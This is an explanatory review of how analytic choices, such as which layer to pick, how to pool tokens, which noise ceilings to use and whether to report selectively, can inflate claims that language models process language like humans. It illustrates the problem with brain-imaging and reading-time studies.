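# Analytic flexibility and selective reporting in claims that language models process language like humans

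## How human-likeness is measured and where the choices arise

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next word. Since the 2010s, researchers in neuroscience, psychology and linguistics have compared such models with people, and many of them have concluded that the models process language in something like the way humans do. There is usually more than one defensible way to analyse the data from these comparisons, and this freedom is called analytic flexibility. Selective reporting means publishing some of the analyses a team ran and leaving out others because of their results. Either can make a model look more or less human-like than it is.

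### What a language model computes

The model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. The lists pass through a series of layers, each of which updates every token's list using the lists of the tokens around it (in the GPT family, only the tokens before it). The numbers at a given layer are that layer's activations. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model used in many brain studies, has 48 layers with 1,600 numbers per token at each, so a ten-token sentence produces 768,000 numbers to analyse. After the last layer, an output step turns the final activations into a probability for every token that could come next.

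Researchers can work with the activations or with the probabilities. When they use probabilities, they usually convert them into surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives a word in its context:

surprisal(word) = −log₂ P(word | preceding words)

A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. The value depends on the model as well as the word, so picking the model is already an analytic choice. Gao, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing alignment of large language models with language processing*, ran several models over the same sentences and got an average next-word loss, which is mean surprisal, of 4.88 from LLaMA 7B, 5.27 from a mid-sized GPT-2 and 5.95 from Gemma-Instruct 7B. Some of the difference may come from how each model splits words into tokens.

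### The human data and the measures

Studies compare language models with human brain recordings, reading times or judgements. Most brain studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in small cubes of tissue called voxels. *Mapping Brains with Language Models* (Karamolegkou, Abdou and Søgaard, 2023) explains that fMRI locates activity well but blurs it over several seconds, while magnetoencephalography (MEG), which picks up the magnetic fields of active neurons, gives better timing. Some studies use electrodes on the surface of the brain. Reading times come from eye-tracking cameras or from experiments in which people press a key to see the next word. Judgements are answers to questions such as whether a sentence is grammatical.

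To compare a model with human reading times, researchers typically fit a regression on simple properties such as word length and frequency, then add the model's surprisal and measure how much the fit improves (the delta log-likelihood). To compare it with human judgements of grammaticality, they either ask the model for a judgement in a prompt or check whether it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one.

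Brain recordings need more machinery. An encoding model is a regression that predicts brain responses from a language model's activations. The researcher fits it on part of the data, separately for each voxel, and then correlates its predictions with the real responses in data that the fit never touched. A brain score summarises the result. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, write it as an average over the m voxels or electrodes:

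brain score = (1/m) × Σ (rᵢ / cᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the correlation between predicted and real responses in voxel i, and cᵢ is that voxel's noise ceiling, an estimate of the best score that the reliability of the human data allows. If a person's brain responds a little differently each time to the same sentence, no model can predict the response perfectly. In the simplest case, where the true response is identical on every repeat and the researcher averages n repeats, the ceiling is

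c = √( signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance / n) )

If the noise variance is four times the signal variance, the ceiling is about 0.45 for one presentation and about 0.85 for an average over ten.

The ceiling has to be estimated because the signal can't be observed without noise, and Maier and colleagues count five estimators in common use. The raw score is divided by the ceiling, so an estimate that is too low inflates the brain score. A raw correlation of 0.20 becomes 0.50 under a ceiling of 0.40, and 0.80 under a ceiling of 0.25. Their derivations and simulations show that the usual estimators fall below the true ceiling when the "repeats" are different people, whose brains express the same signal in different places and at different strengths. This may explain why published scores so often exceed the estimated ceiling. Antonello, Vaidya and Huth (2023) note in *Scaling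 laws for language encoding models in fMRI* that chance can also push scores above it in single voxels. When only a lower bound on the ceiling is available, Maier and colleagues recommend reporting an interval from the raw score to the normalised score, capped at 1. They tested the estimators on recordings of people looking at pictures or watching television, so the size of the error in language data is still unknown.

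Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares distances between stimuli instead of fitting a regression. The researcher measures how far apart each pair of stimuli is in the model's activations, does the same for the brain responses, and correlates the two sets of distances. A hundred sentences give 4,950 pairs. A high correlation means that sentences with similar activations in the model also tend to produce similar brain responses.

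### An imaginary study, from scan to headline

Suppose a team scans ten people while they read 400 sentences, arranged in short passages, and wants to compare the scans with a 24-layer language model. The steps below broadly follow the description of an encoding study in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026).

- The team cleans the scans and reduces them to one response per sentence. It decides which participants moved too much, how to remove slow drifts in the signal, and which voxels count as language areas.
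- It runs the sentences through the model and picks a layer. There are 24.
- A sentence has many tokens but only one brain response, so the team must combine the tokens' activations into one vector. This is pooling. It can keep the last token or average all of them: 2 options.
- It divides the data into a part for fitting and a part for testing. It can hold out whole passages (a contiguous split) or draw sentences at random, so that neighbours from one passage land on both sides (a shuffled split): 2 options.
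- It scores the predictions by Pearson correlation, by explained variance, or by pairwise matching accuracy, which is the share of cases where the predicted response to a sentence resembles the real one more than it resembles the response to another sentence: 3 options.
- It divides by a noise ceiling, which it estimates from split halves of the data or by predicting one participant from the others: 2 options.
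- It decides which simpler explanations to control for, such as sentence length, and writes the headline: "Language model captures 80% of explainable brain activity."

A specification is one complete set of analytic choices, from data preparation to the final statistic. Counting only the steps with a stated number of options, the team has 24 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 576 specifications, and the headline result comes from one of them. Including three ways of defining language areas and two candidate models would raise the count to 3,456.

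The 576 specifications amount to fewer than 576 independent attempts, because adjacent layers have similar activations, and correlation and explained variance mostly rise and fall together. If the model bore no relation to the brain and the team tested every specification at the 5% level with a valid test, about 29 would still be significant on average. The overlap doesn't change that average, but it makes false positives tend to occur together. Some specifications are less defensible than others. Hadidi and colleagues, for example, reject shuffled splits, and excluding those would halve the number. But which ones to exclude is also debatable.

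Karamolegkou and colleagues surveyed more than 30 studies, which used 10 datasets and 8 metrics between them. Studies of judgements and other behaviour involve further choices. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025), which concerns models used in place of human respondents, lists several, including temperature (how much randomness enters the model's choice of words) and how much the model reasons before answering. It suggests that such choices may contribute to the mixed conclusions about whether models simulate people well.

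### Where the concern came from

Concern about analytic flexibility predates language models. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) measured how a few ordinary choices affect the rate of false findings. They drew random numbers for two groups of 20, with no real difference between the groups, and allowed some freedom in the analysis. Across 15,000 samples per scenario, they counted how often at least one permitted analysis reached p < .05, which should happen 5% of the time.

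| Freedom allowed | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Use either of two outcome measures, or their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 observations per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| Control for gender, or for its interaction with the treatment | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and report any two, or all three | 12.6% |
| Outcome measures and extra observations | 14.4% |
| Outcome measures, extra observations and gender | 30.9% |
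| All four | 60.7% |

"False-Positive Psychology" also reports a real experiment with an impossible result. Undergraduates who listened to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger, by their dates of birth, than those who heard another song (p = .040). The short version of the report describes 20 students and a control for father's age. The full version adds that there were 34 students and a third song, that the students answered many other questions, and that the researchers checked the results after roughly every ten participants. Without the control for father's age, p was .33.

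Simmons and colleagues' survey of outlier rules is the part of their work most relevant to reading-time research. In roughly 30 psychology articles, they found cut-offs for a "too slow" response ranging from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds, along with several rules based on percentiles or standard deviations. None of these rules was necessarily wrong, so researchers could easily justify any of them afterwards.

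Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that analytic flexibility can undermine a p-value even when a researcher truthfully reports running only one analysis, if a different dataset would have led to a different one. They write a test as T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ stands for all the analytic choices. A researcher who fixes φ beforehand gets the test's stated error rate. Trying every φ and reporting the best result is well known to inflate that rate. The intermediate case is T(y; φ(y)), in which the researcher runs a single test but chooses it after looking at the data. Because a p-value describes what would happen over repeated datasets, it depends on which analyses the researcher would have run on the others.

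"The Garden of Forking Paths" gives the example of a mathematics test set in either a health-care or a military context, with the hypothesis that Democrats and Republicans do better in different contexts. An effect found only among men would fit the hypothesis, since men may be more ideological, but so would an effect found only among women, since women may be more sensitive to context. Similarly, a team comparing a language model with brain recordings might notice a higher score at layer 14 and then test that layer because middle layers are said to carry syntax. If the higher score had been at layer 22, the team could have said that late layers carry meaning.

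The 61% figure does not transfer directly to this field, for two reasons. First, Gelman and Loken acknowledge that the problem shrinks when effects and samples are large and measurements are precise. Some language studies come closer to those conditions than others; the three datasets that Hadidi and colleagues re-analysed had ten, five and five participants, though each participant supplied many responses. Second, researchers in this field seldom dispute whether a score is statistically significant. Caucheteux and King (2022), in *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing*, found that even untrained networks, with random internal settings, predicted fMRI responses at a mean correlation of 0.019, with p below 10⁻¹⁶. Flexible analysis can mainly distort the size of a score, or which model or layer scores highest.

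### Four problems that get run together

Critics of this literature tend to raise analytic flexibility, selective reporting, data reuse and confounds together. Each can occur without the others, and they need different remedies.

Analytic flexibility can lead to different conclusions even without selective reporting. Two laboratories could receive the same scans and each commit in advance to one sensible specification, one averaging over tokens and the other keeping the last token. They could publish everything and still reach different conclusions, and a reader of either paper would not learn how much the result depended on pooling. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) measured this kind of spread in a behavioural case, anchoring, which is people's tendency to let an arbitrary number pull their estimates towards it. Across 2,430 specifications, all included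 in the published curve, language models showed human-like anchoring, no anchoring, or the reverse, depending on the specification.

Selective reporting can occur without any flexibility in the analysis. A laboratory could fix one specification, apply it unchanged to six datasets, and publish only the two results with high scores. Simmons and colleagues concede that their remedy, fuller disclosure within each article, cannot reveal this, because the missing studies are never written up as articles.

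Using the same data to choose a layer and to test it can inflate the score even when researchers have no freedom in the analysis and report every result. Suppose a team commits in advance to reporting whichever of a model's 24 layers scores highest on the test data, and also publishes all 24 scores. The top score is still too high on average, because the layer probably ranked first partly by luck. *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (2026) acknowledges this bias in its own layer scores, and Hadidi and colleagues state that they focus on the layer that does best on the test set. Testing on held-out data, used neither to fit the model nor to choose among analyses, would remove the bias.

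A confound can remain even in a study with one preregistered analysis, full reporting and clean held-out data. Karamolegkou and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which brain responses register only whether a word is long or short, and an encoding model learns exactly this. In pairwise matching, half of all pairs consist of one long and one short word. The model gets all of those right and guesses on the rest, where it is right half the time. Its accuracy is 0.75, in the middle of the 0.7 to 0.8 range that the surveyed studies tend to report, although it has learned nothing about language beyond word length. Addressing this confound requires a control for word length.

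### Three claims of rising strength

How much these problems matter depends on what a study claims. The most modest claim, that a model's features predict human data, has broad support. Caucheteux and King trained 32 network architectures to 100 different stages each and found that brain scores correlated with the networks' accuracy at predicting words (0.57 for fMRI and 0.77 for MEG).

A stronger claim is that the model and the brain represent language in similar ways. Prediction does not establish this, because a regression can use a few features out of 1,600 and ignore how the rest are arranged. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) describes a direct test of this gap between prediction and similarity, using vision models. The researchers fitted twenty models to 4.5 million human judgements about which of three objects is the odd one out. They then generated artificial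 judgements from one model at a time, fitted all twenty to those, and found that the best-fitting model was not always the one that had generated the data. For language, Parra (2026), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, offers some support for similar representations, finding that correlations between models' internal states and fMRI responses persisted with fewer dimensions and under new similarity measures. These results answer two technical objections but leave open what the shared structure consists of. For this reason, Feghhi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, warn that relying too heavily on brain scores invites over-interpretation.

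The strongest claim is that people and models arrive at their results by the same steps. Schrimpf and colleagues came close to it in *The neural architecture of language* (2021), the most cited study in this line of work. GPT-2 XL accounted for all the explainable variance in one of their datasets, and models that were better at next-word prediction had higher brain scores. As Hadidi and colleagues quote them, they took this as evidence that "predictive processing fundamentally shapes the language comprehension mechanisms in the human brain". But a model can predict brain activity well without following the same steps as the brain. *Linguistics and human brain* (2026), a review, gives the example that surface statistics about words might predict brain activity during syntactic processing without any parsing of the sentence.

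Researchers have to intervene to tell the routes apart. In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) did this for a claim about reasoning. In an earlier study, researchers had found that models write longer chains of reasoning on the problems that take people longer, and had interpreted this as a sign that those problems demand more thinking from both. Vankov and colleagues lengthened, shortened or removed the reasoning of one model, gpt-oss-120b, and its accuracy barely changed on five of six tasks. The model also wrote about as much for single-digit sums as for double-digit ones, which take people longer. They tested only one model, but if its written reasoning served the same function as thinking time does for people, shortening or removing it should have lowered accuracy.

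Experiments that intervene on models can also support claims that models are human-like. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) compared models trained to predict brain activity badly with control models that kept their brain alignment. In one comparison, the misaligned models did worse on tests of linguistic competence, though the difference fell just short of the usual significance threshold (p = 0.055), while models tuned to predict the brain better did clearly better than the controls (p < 0.001). This is better evidence than a correlation that whatever makes a model predict the brain also helps it with language. But the finding would hold even if brains and models extracted the relevant information by quite different steps.

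## Choosing the best of many layers: a brain-imaging study of creative thinking

Researchers who compare language models with the brain often score every layer of a model and report the highest score. This is reasonable because layers hold different kinds of information, and nobody knows in advance which one should resemble a given brain region. But the highest score is partly due to luck, and a short calculation gives a rough estimate of how much.

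### How far the maximum overstates the truth

Take a model with 24 layers, none of which bears any relation to the brain, and suppose that the 24 scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of n draws lies below x only if all of them do. This has probability Φ(x)ⁿ, where Φ(x) is the chance that a single draw lies below x. Differentiating gives the distribution of the highest score, and its average is

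E[max] = ∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

where φ is the normal density. For n = 24 this comes to about 1.95, so the best of 24 useless layers scores nearly two standard deviations above zero on average. The chance that at least one of them passes a one-sided 5% test is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%.

Real layers are not independent, because each one makes a fairly small change to the activations of the layer before. A simple way to allow for this is to give every pair of layers the same correlation ρ and split each layer's noise into a shared part C and a private part Eᵢ:

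noiseᵢ = √ρ · C + √(1 − ρ) · Eᵢ

The shared part raises or lowers all the layers together, so it doesn't affect which layer scores highest, and it averages out to zero. The expected excess therefore comes only from the part specific to each layer, and equals the figure for independent layers multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.9, this reduces the excess from 1.95 to 0.62.

| Layers | Expected excess, independent noise | Expected excess, ρ = 0.9 | Chance that at least one independent layer passes a 5% test |
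|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.63 | 0.52 | 46% |
| 24 | 1.95 | 0.62 | 71% |
| 48 | 2.23 | 0.71 | 91% |
| 80 | 2.43 | 0.77 | 98% |

Going from 24 to 48 layers raises the expected best score by only 0.28 standard deviations with independent noise and 0.09 with ρ = 0.9. The amount of noise in each score matters more. If every layer has a true score of 0.20 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of 24 will average about 0.30 with independent noise and 0.23 with ρ = 0.9. Doubling the standard deviation doubles the amount by which the average best score exceeds the true score.

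All of this assumes that the layers are equally good. When one layer is truly better, it scores highest because of its quality, and noise is as likely to lower its score as to raise it. With two independent layers of equal quality, the higher score overstates the true value by 0.56 standard deviations on average. If one layer is truly better by three standard deviations, the overstatement falls to about 0.01.

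### The same argument over voxels

Neuroimaging researchers argued publicly about this problem in 2009, with voxels in place of layers. In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) were puzzled by studies that reported correlations above 0.8 between people's scores on a personality or emotion scale and activity somewhere in the brain. Noise in two measures limits how strongly they can correlate. Vul and colleagues put the reliability of such scales at about 0.8 and that of fMRI at about 0.7, so even a perfect underlying relationship should give an observed correlation of at most about √(0.8 × 0.7), or 0.75.

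Vul and colleagues asked the researchers behind 55 articles how they had calculated their correlations, and received replies for 53. In 28 cases the researchers had correlated the behavioural measure with every voxel, kept the voxels where the correlation was high, and reported the correlation in those voxels from the same data. Vul and colleagues simulated this procedure on pure noise, with 10 subjects and 10,000 voxels. With ten subjects, a positive correlation must exceed 0.7 to reach p < .01, so keeping only the voxels that passed this threshold guaranteed a high correlation. They also applied the method to 3,315 securities over ten trading days and found a set whose prices correlated at −0.87 with the temperature on Adak Island, Alaska.

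Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues described the general error in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009). They called it double dipping, which means using the same data to select what to analyse and then to analyse it, when the result is not independent of the selection. They read all 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008 and found at least one such analysis in 57 of them (42%). Another 20 papers gave too little detail to tell.

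One of their demonstrations separates a real effect from an artefact. They tried to decode, from activity in a visual region, both what kind of object a person was looking at and which of two questions the person was answering about it. When they used all the data to choose the voxels, both decoders were more than 90% accurate, but so were decoders trained on random numbers. When they chose the voxels on separate data, accuracy fell to chance (50%) for the question and to about 75% for the kind of object, which was still significant.

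Several researchers thought the criticism went too far. Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009) replied in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* that searching the whole brain for correlations is a valid single-step way to find regions, and that reporting the correlation afterwards only describes what the search found. Nichols and Poline (2009) called the argument overstated in their *Commentary on Vul et al.* and said it came down to points the field already knew. Lazar (2009) described the problem in *Discussion of “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies”* as selection bias, which is old and not unique to fMRI. Yarkoni (2009) agreed in *Big Correlations in Little Studies* that the correlations were grossly inflated, but blamed small samples combined with strict significance thresholds. His simulations suggested that the inflation might be even worse than Vul and colleagues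 had found.

Much of this disagreement was about whether the effects existed, and the two sides were closer on how large they were. Five participants with differing views, including Vul and Nichols, later answered the same questions in *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis*. They agreed that circular estimates are not useful measures of effect size, but disagreed about whether anyone should ever publish them. Nichols added that the bias shrinks to zero as the true effect grows, as in the example of the two layers.

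That agreement matters for language models because a brain score is an effect size. Arguing that the effect is real, even if the number is too high, doesn't help much when the number is the finding. However, choosing among a few dozen layers is much milder selection than choosing among 10,000 voxels, where the highest of that many independent draws averages 3.85 standard deviations above zero.

### Alignment during creative thinking

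*Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking*, by Mete Ismayilzada and colleagues, reports scores both with and without this kind of selection. The researchers used existing fMRI recordings of 170 people thinking up original uses for everyday objects. In a control task, the same people thought of an object's physical properties. For "kite", one participant answered "a paper to write on" in the creative task and "rectangular" in the control task. The researchers removed 8 participants who had not followed the instructions, had not responded, or had brain data of a different size from everyone else's. Each person saw about 23 of the 46 objects in each task.

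The models received the same instructions with the name of the object filled in. Ismayilzada and colleagues recorded each model's activations at every layer, once after the prompt and again after the model had written its answer. They used RSA because about 23 objects per participant are too few to fit an encoding model. These objects gave about 253 pairwise distances per participant, which the researchers correlated with the corresponding distances in each layer. They divided each correlation by the participant's noise ceiling and took the median over participants. A model's alignment score was the highest median across its layers.

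They did this for three brain networks. Two of them, the default mode network and the frontoparietal network, have established roles in creative thought. The third, the somatomotor network, served as a control.

Across 24 models with between 270 million and 72 billion parameters, alignment with the default mode network after the prompt correlated with model size (r = 0.55) and with how creative the model's answers were, as graded by another language model (r = 0.52). Both correlations were weaker when alignment was measured after the models had written their answers. In the control task, the correlation with size was 0.09. Replacing the instructions with an empty prompt or a row of # characters left no significant correlations.

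The evidence that the alignment is specific to creativity is weaker than those controls suggest. A significant correlation in one task and a non-significant one in the other do not show that the correlations differ. The level of alignment was also similar in the two tasks under most settings. In the setting behind the size correlation, median alignment was 0.44 in the creative task and 0.34 in the control task, but half of the 24 models scored higher in the control task.

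### Choosing the layer on other people

Larger models usually have more layers (in this set the two correlated at 0.94), and the best score from more layers tends to be higher by chance. Layer selection alone could therefore have produced the correlation between size and alignment. To test this, Ismayilzada and colleagues divided the participants into five groups, chose each model's best layer using four of them, and measured alignment at that layer in the fifth. They did this with each group left out in turn, repeated the procedure with 20 different divisions, and averaged the results.

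Alignment fell by a median of 0.13, or 33% of the original value. The drop was largest for the smallest model, Gemma-3-270M, whose score fell from 0.278 to 0.011. The score of the largest model, Qwen2.5-72B, barely changed, going from 0.565 to 0.557. The original scores therefore made Gemma appear about half as aligned as Qwen, when it had almost no alignment.

The correlation with size survived, at 0.56 compared with 0.55 before. Models with more layers lost less (r = −0.48 between the number of layers and the drop), whereas they would be expected to lose more if the number of layers were driving the inflation. The number of layers should make only a modest difference. With independent noise, the expected excess would be 1.82 standard deviations for the 18 layers of Gemma-3-270M and 2.43 for the 80 layers of Qwen2.5-72B. It matters much more whether a model has a layer that is clearly better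 than the rest. Qwen seems to have one, or a run of neighbouring layers that are about equally good, so choosing on different participants leads to much the same score. If Gemma's layers are all close to zero, the highest is highest by chance, and its advantage disappears with new participants.

This also explains why the correlation with size didn't depend on the selection. Taking the maximum inflated the scores of weakly aligned models most, and these were mostly small. Small models therefore looked more like large ones, which would tend to hide a correlation with size.

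Ismayilzada and colleagues support this explanation with a negative correlation (r = −0.81) between a model's drop and its alignment after the correction. Part of that correlation comes from calculating the drop as the original score minus the corrected score. An error that makes the corrected score too low also makes the drop too large, so the two would correlate negatively even if nothing else connected them. The contrast between Gemma and Qwen is more convincing, because their drops differ by a factor of more than 30.

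The 33% figure probably also overstates the inflation a little. A layer chosen on four fifths of the participants will sometimes not be the model's truly best layer, so part of the drop comes from picking a worse layer rather than from removing luck. Ismayilzada and colleagues estimated each noise ceiling by comparing a participant with the average of the others, and Maier and colleagues found that ceilings estimated across people tend to be too low. Low ceilings would inflate the alignment scores both before and after the correction, so they affect the 0.13 more than the 33%.

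### New participants, same objects

The check tests whether the result holds for new people, but not for new objects, because all five groups of participants thought about the same 46 objects. Suppose a layer happens to place "kite", "brick" and "candle" at distances that match the human pattern, for some reason peculiar to those words. The match would appear again in every new group, so the layer would pass the check, even though it might fail with a different list of objects.

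In "Everything You Never Wanted to Know About Circular Analysis", Kriegeskorte argues that calling two datasets independent means little without saying which aspects of them are independent. The five researchers agreed that a claim about the population must be tested on new subjects, but that new data from the same subjects are enough for a claim about those subjects alone. By the same reasoning, a claim about how models and brains represent objects in general must be tested on new objects.

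Holding out objects would have been hard in this study. A fifth of the list is about nine objects, and a participant who saw half of those in the creative task would have only six to ten distances, very few to correlate. Splitting the list in half would leave roughly 55 to 66 distances per person. A noisier check might still have been worth running, because the study sampled far fewer objects (46) than people (162).

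### Other choices in the study

The results depended on how the researchers pooled activations across tokens, as well as on the choice of layer. The correlation with size appeared when they kept the last token's activations, and the correlation with creativity appeared when they averaged over tokens. Each was weaker under the other method. The best layer was most often 15–25% of the way through the model with the last token, but in the final 15% with averaging. A claim about where in a model the resemblance peaks is therefore less well supported than a claim about how strong it is. For a model like Gemma-3-270M, the position of the peak may be only noise.

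Ismayilzada and colleagues acknowledge that they ran many correlations and that some would be significant by chance. They apply a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, but they count only the three positive effects that the article claims. The correlation between alignment and model size remains significant at p = 0.016. Two networks, two model properties, two stages and two pooling methods make 16 correlations for the creative task alone, and multiplying by 16 instead of 3 would raise the p-value to about 0.085. This is a strict standard because the 16 tests overlap, and the corresponding rank correlation (0.65, p < 0.001) would still be significant under it. Alignment also rose with size within the Gemma family (r = 0.90, five models) and within the Qwen family (r = 0.89, six models), where training data and architecture differ less. Overall, the correlation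 with size looks fairly solid. The correlation with creativity looks less solid because it falls from 0.52 to 0.40 without Gemma-3-270M, and the rank correlation is only 0.26 and not significant.

The article's most striking claim is that a Llama model fine-tuned on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 showed negative alignment with the brain activity behind people's more creative answers. Human raters had scored the answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers tried three cut-offs for what counted as creative. Using the last token, they found that the model's alignment for the creative answers was 0.03 with a cut-off of 1.75, −0.09 with 2.0 and −0.49 with 2.25. Only the last of these had a confidence interval that excluded zero. Averaging over tokens gave −0.02, −0.17 and −0.25, and only the interval for −0.17 excluded zero. Ismayilzada and colleagues published the results for all three cut-offs, so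 readers can see that most of the estimates are negative but that their size depends heavily on the cut-off. A related Qwen model did not reproduce the negative alignment.

### Comparisons from outside brain alignment

A drop of a third is large, and other measurements suggest that published scores should not generally be lowered by that much. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) predicted whether an answer was correct using probes, which are small classifiers that read a property from a model's activations. To check for inflation, they used nested cross-validation, which makes the choices within the training data and scores them on data not used to make them. For Qwen2-7B, accuracy was 0.905 with this method and 0.910 with the ordinary one, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For GPT-2 Large, the nested figure was higher, at 0.788 against 0.761.

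Cho and colleagues conclude that selection did not inflate their results, but it is unclear how far their check covers the choice of layer. They describe it as selecting both the layer and the number of dimensions the probe could use, yet their detailed protocol lists candidate values only for the dimensions. The ordinary figure also came from a fixed setting of eight dimensions rather than the best of several, so there was no inflation from that choice for the check to correct. The comparison does show, for two of the eleven models, that the fixed setting was reasonable.

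Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, measured the effect of layer choice directly. They studied networks trained on electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity from the scalp, rather than language models. Probes used the networks' activations to predict, for example, whether a person had Alzheimer's disease or which movement a person was imagining. The researchers compared the layer that did best on the test data with the layer that did best on separate validation data. They made this comparison 36 times, using trained and untrained versions of six models on three datasets.

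Choosing the layer on validation data lowered the peak by 0.034 on average and by up to 0.191. The drop varied widely by dataset, averaging 0.075 on the Alzheimer's dataset and 0.016 and 0.011 on the two imagined-movement datasets, as calculated from the individual results. The Alzheimer's test set had 159 short recordings from just four people, while the other two had 1,152 and 2,600. The datasets also differ in other ways, and one uses a different accuracy measure, but the pattern is what one would expect if noisier test scores leave more room for luck.

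The way researchers chose the layer also changed some of the conclusions. In 9 of the 36 comparisons, an intermediate layer beat the final layer when they chose it on test data but lost when they chose it on validation data. One model's intermediate layer went from a lead of 0.006 to a deficit of 0.139. In 11 comparisons, the intermediate layer kept a real advantage. The largest, 0.202, was in a model that Jeon and colleagues had built, but an early layer in the untrained version of the same network also had an advantage of 0.183. The advantage therefore came almost entirely from the network's design rather than its training.

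## Reading times: the final layer against the internal layers

Correcting for the choice of layer did not remove the main correlation in the study of creative thinking, but in research on reading times, the choice of layer reversed a conclusion. Several studies that took surprisal from each model's last layer had found that large language models predict human reading times worse than small ones, and some researchers concluded that large models are poor models of human reading. Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, also took surprisal from earlier layers and found that large models then fitted the data as well as small ones or better.

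### What surprisal adds to a regression

People read long, rare and unexpected words more slowly, and a hard word often slows them down on the next word or two as well. To separate these influences, Kuribayashi and colleagues fit a regression to each word's average reading time:

time(wₜ) = β₀ + β₁·s(wₜ) + β₂·s(wₜ₋₁) + β₃·s(wₜ₋₂) + terms for the length and frequency of all three words + error

Here wₜ is the current word and s is surprisal. They then fit the regression again without s(wₜ). Each version has a log-likelihood, which is higher when the regression makes the observed times more probable. Delta log-likelihood (ΔLL) is the first log-likelihood minus the second. If the errors are normally distributed, it comes to this per word:

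ΔLL = ½ × ln(V₀ / V₁)

V₀ is the regression's unexplained variance when the word's own surprisal is left out, and V₁ is its unexplained variance when that surprisal is included. Kuribayashi and colleagues multiply the result by 1,000, and the scores below use the same scale. A score of 10 means that V₁ is about 2% smaller than V₀.

### Larger models, poorer fits

Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, compared 17 models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT families, ranging from 124 million to 66 billion parameters. They used reading times from Natural Stories, in which 181 people pressed a key to reveal each word of ten stories, and eye-tracking records from the Dundee corpus, in which ten people read 67 newspaper editorials.

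In every model family and on both datasets, surprisal from the smallest model improved the regression most, and larger models improved it less. The trend was significant in five of the six comparisons, and in the sixth (GPT-2 on Natural Stories) p was 0.07. With the large models' surprisal, the regression predicted reading times that were too short for nouns and adjectives, particularly names. Oh and Schuler suggest that a model trained on vast amounts of text can predict these words easily when a human reader can't.

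Later work supports the finding. In *The Depth of a Prediction*, Riccio and Maturo (2026) scored ten models on text they had not used to fit the regressions. The benefit of last-layer surprisal shrank with model size in 18 of 24 combinations of model family and reading corpus.

Oh and Schuler's procedure doesn't look like a search for a striking result. They set aside half of each dataset for significance testing, and the last layer is the obvious source of surprisal because it produces the model's actual prediction. But they tested only one layer in each of their OPT models, which have between 12 and 64 layers.

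### Predictions from inside the model

With the logit lens, a researcher applies the model's output step to a layer ℓ before the last:

pₗ = softmax(W · LayerNorm(hₗ))

hₗ is the layer's activations, LayerNorm rescales them, W holds one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Earlier layers may encode information in a different form from the one that W expects. The tuned lens therefore replaces hₗ with Aₗhₗ + bₗ, where Aₗ and bₗ are a correction for that layer. Its developers trained the correction on ordinary text, so that each layer's output would match the last layer's as closely as possible. No human data entered the training.

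Kuribayashi and colleagues applied the logit lens to 21 models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families, and the tuned lens to the 14 for which one was available. Their 15 datasets cover four kinds of measurement:

- Self-paced reading is the time before a person presses a key for the next word.
- Gaze duration is the time the eyes stay on a word before first leaving it.
- Maze time is how long people take to choose which of two words continues the sentence.
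- The N400 is a change in electrical activity on the scalp that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word.

The table gives average scores for layers in the first, middle and last fifth of the models.

| Data | Logit lens: first | Middle | Last | Tuned lens: first | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dundee, gaze duration | 16.49 | 17.41 | 10.44 | 17.10 | 15.39 | 10.49 |
| Natural Stories, self-paced reading | 23.59 | 21.16 | 7.11 | 16.88 | 11.36 | 6.32 |
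| Natural Stories, Maze | 1.63 | 8.22 | 31.81 | 9.70 | 24.15 | 39.63 |
| UCL, self-paced reading | 24.51 | 18.84 | 1.81 | 15.78 | 4.87 | 1.27 |
| UCL, N400 | 57.45 | 14.01 | 32.26 | 11.31 | 16.19 | 37.11 |
| Filler sentences, gaze duration | 8.93 | 8.44 | 12.01 | 8.94 | 12.91 | 14.00 |

Logit-lens surprisal from the first fifth of the layers reduced the unexplained variance in self-paced reading times for Natural Stories by about 4.6%, compared with about 1.4% for the last fifth. Maze times for the same stories showed the opposite pattern, with 0.3% for the first fifth and 6.2% for the last.

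Kuribayashi and colleagues then correlated the score of each model's best layer with model size for 34 combinations of dataset, measure and lens. The average correlation was significantly above zero. With last layers only, the results were mixed, and larger models often did worse. The exception was the Natural Stories Maze times, which larger models still fitted worse even at their best layers.

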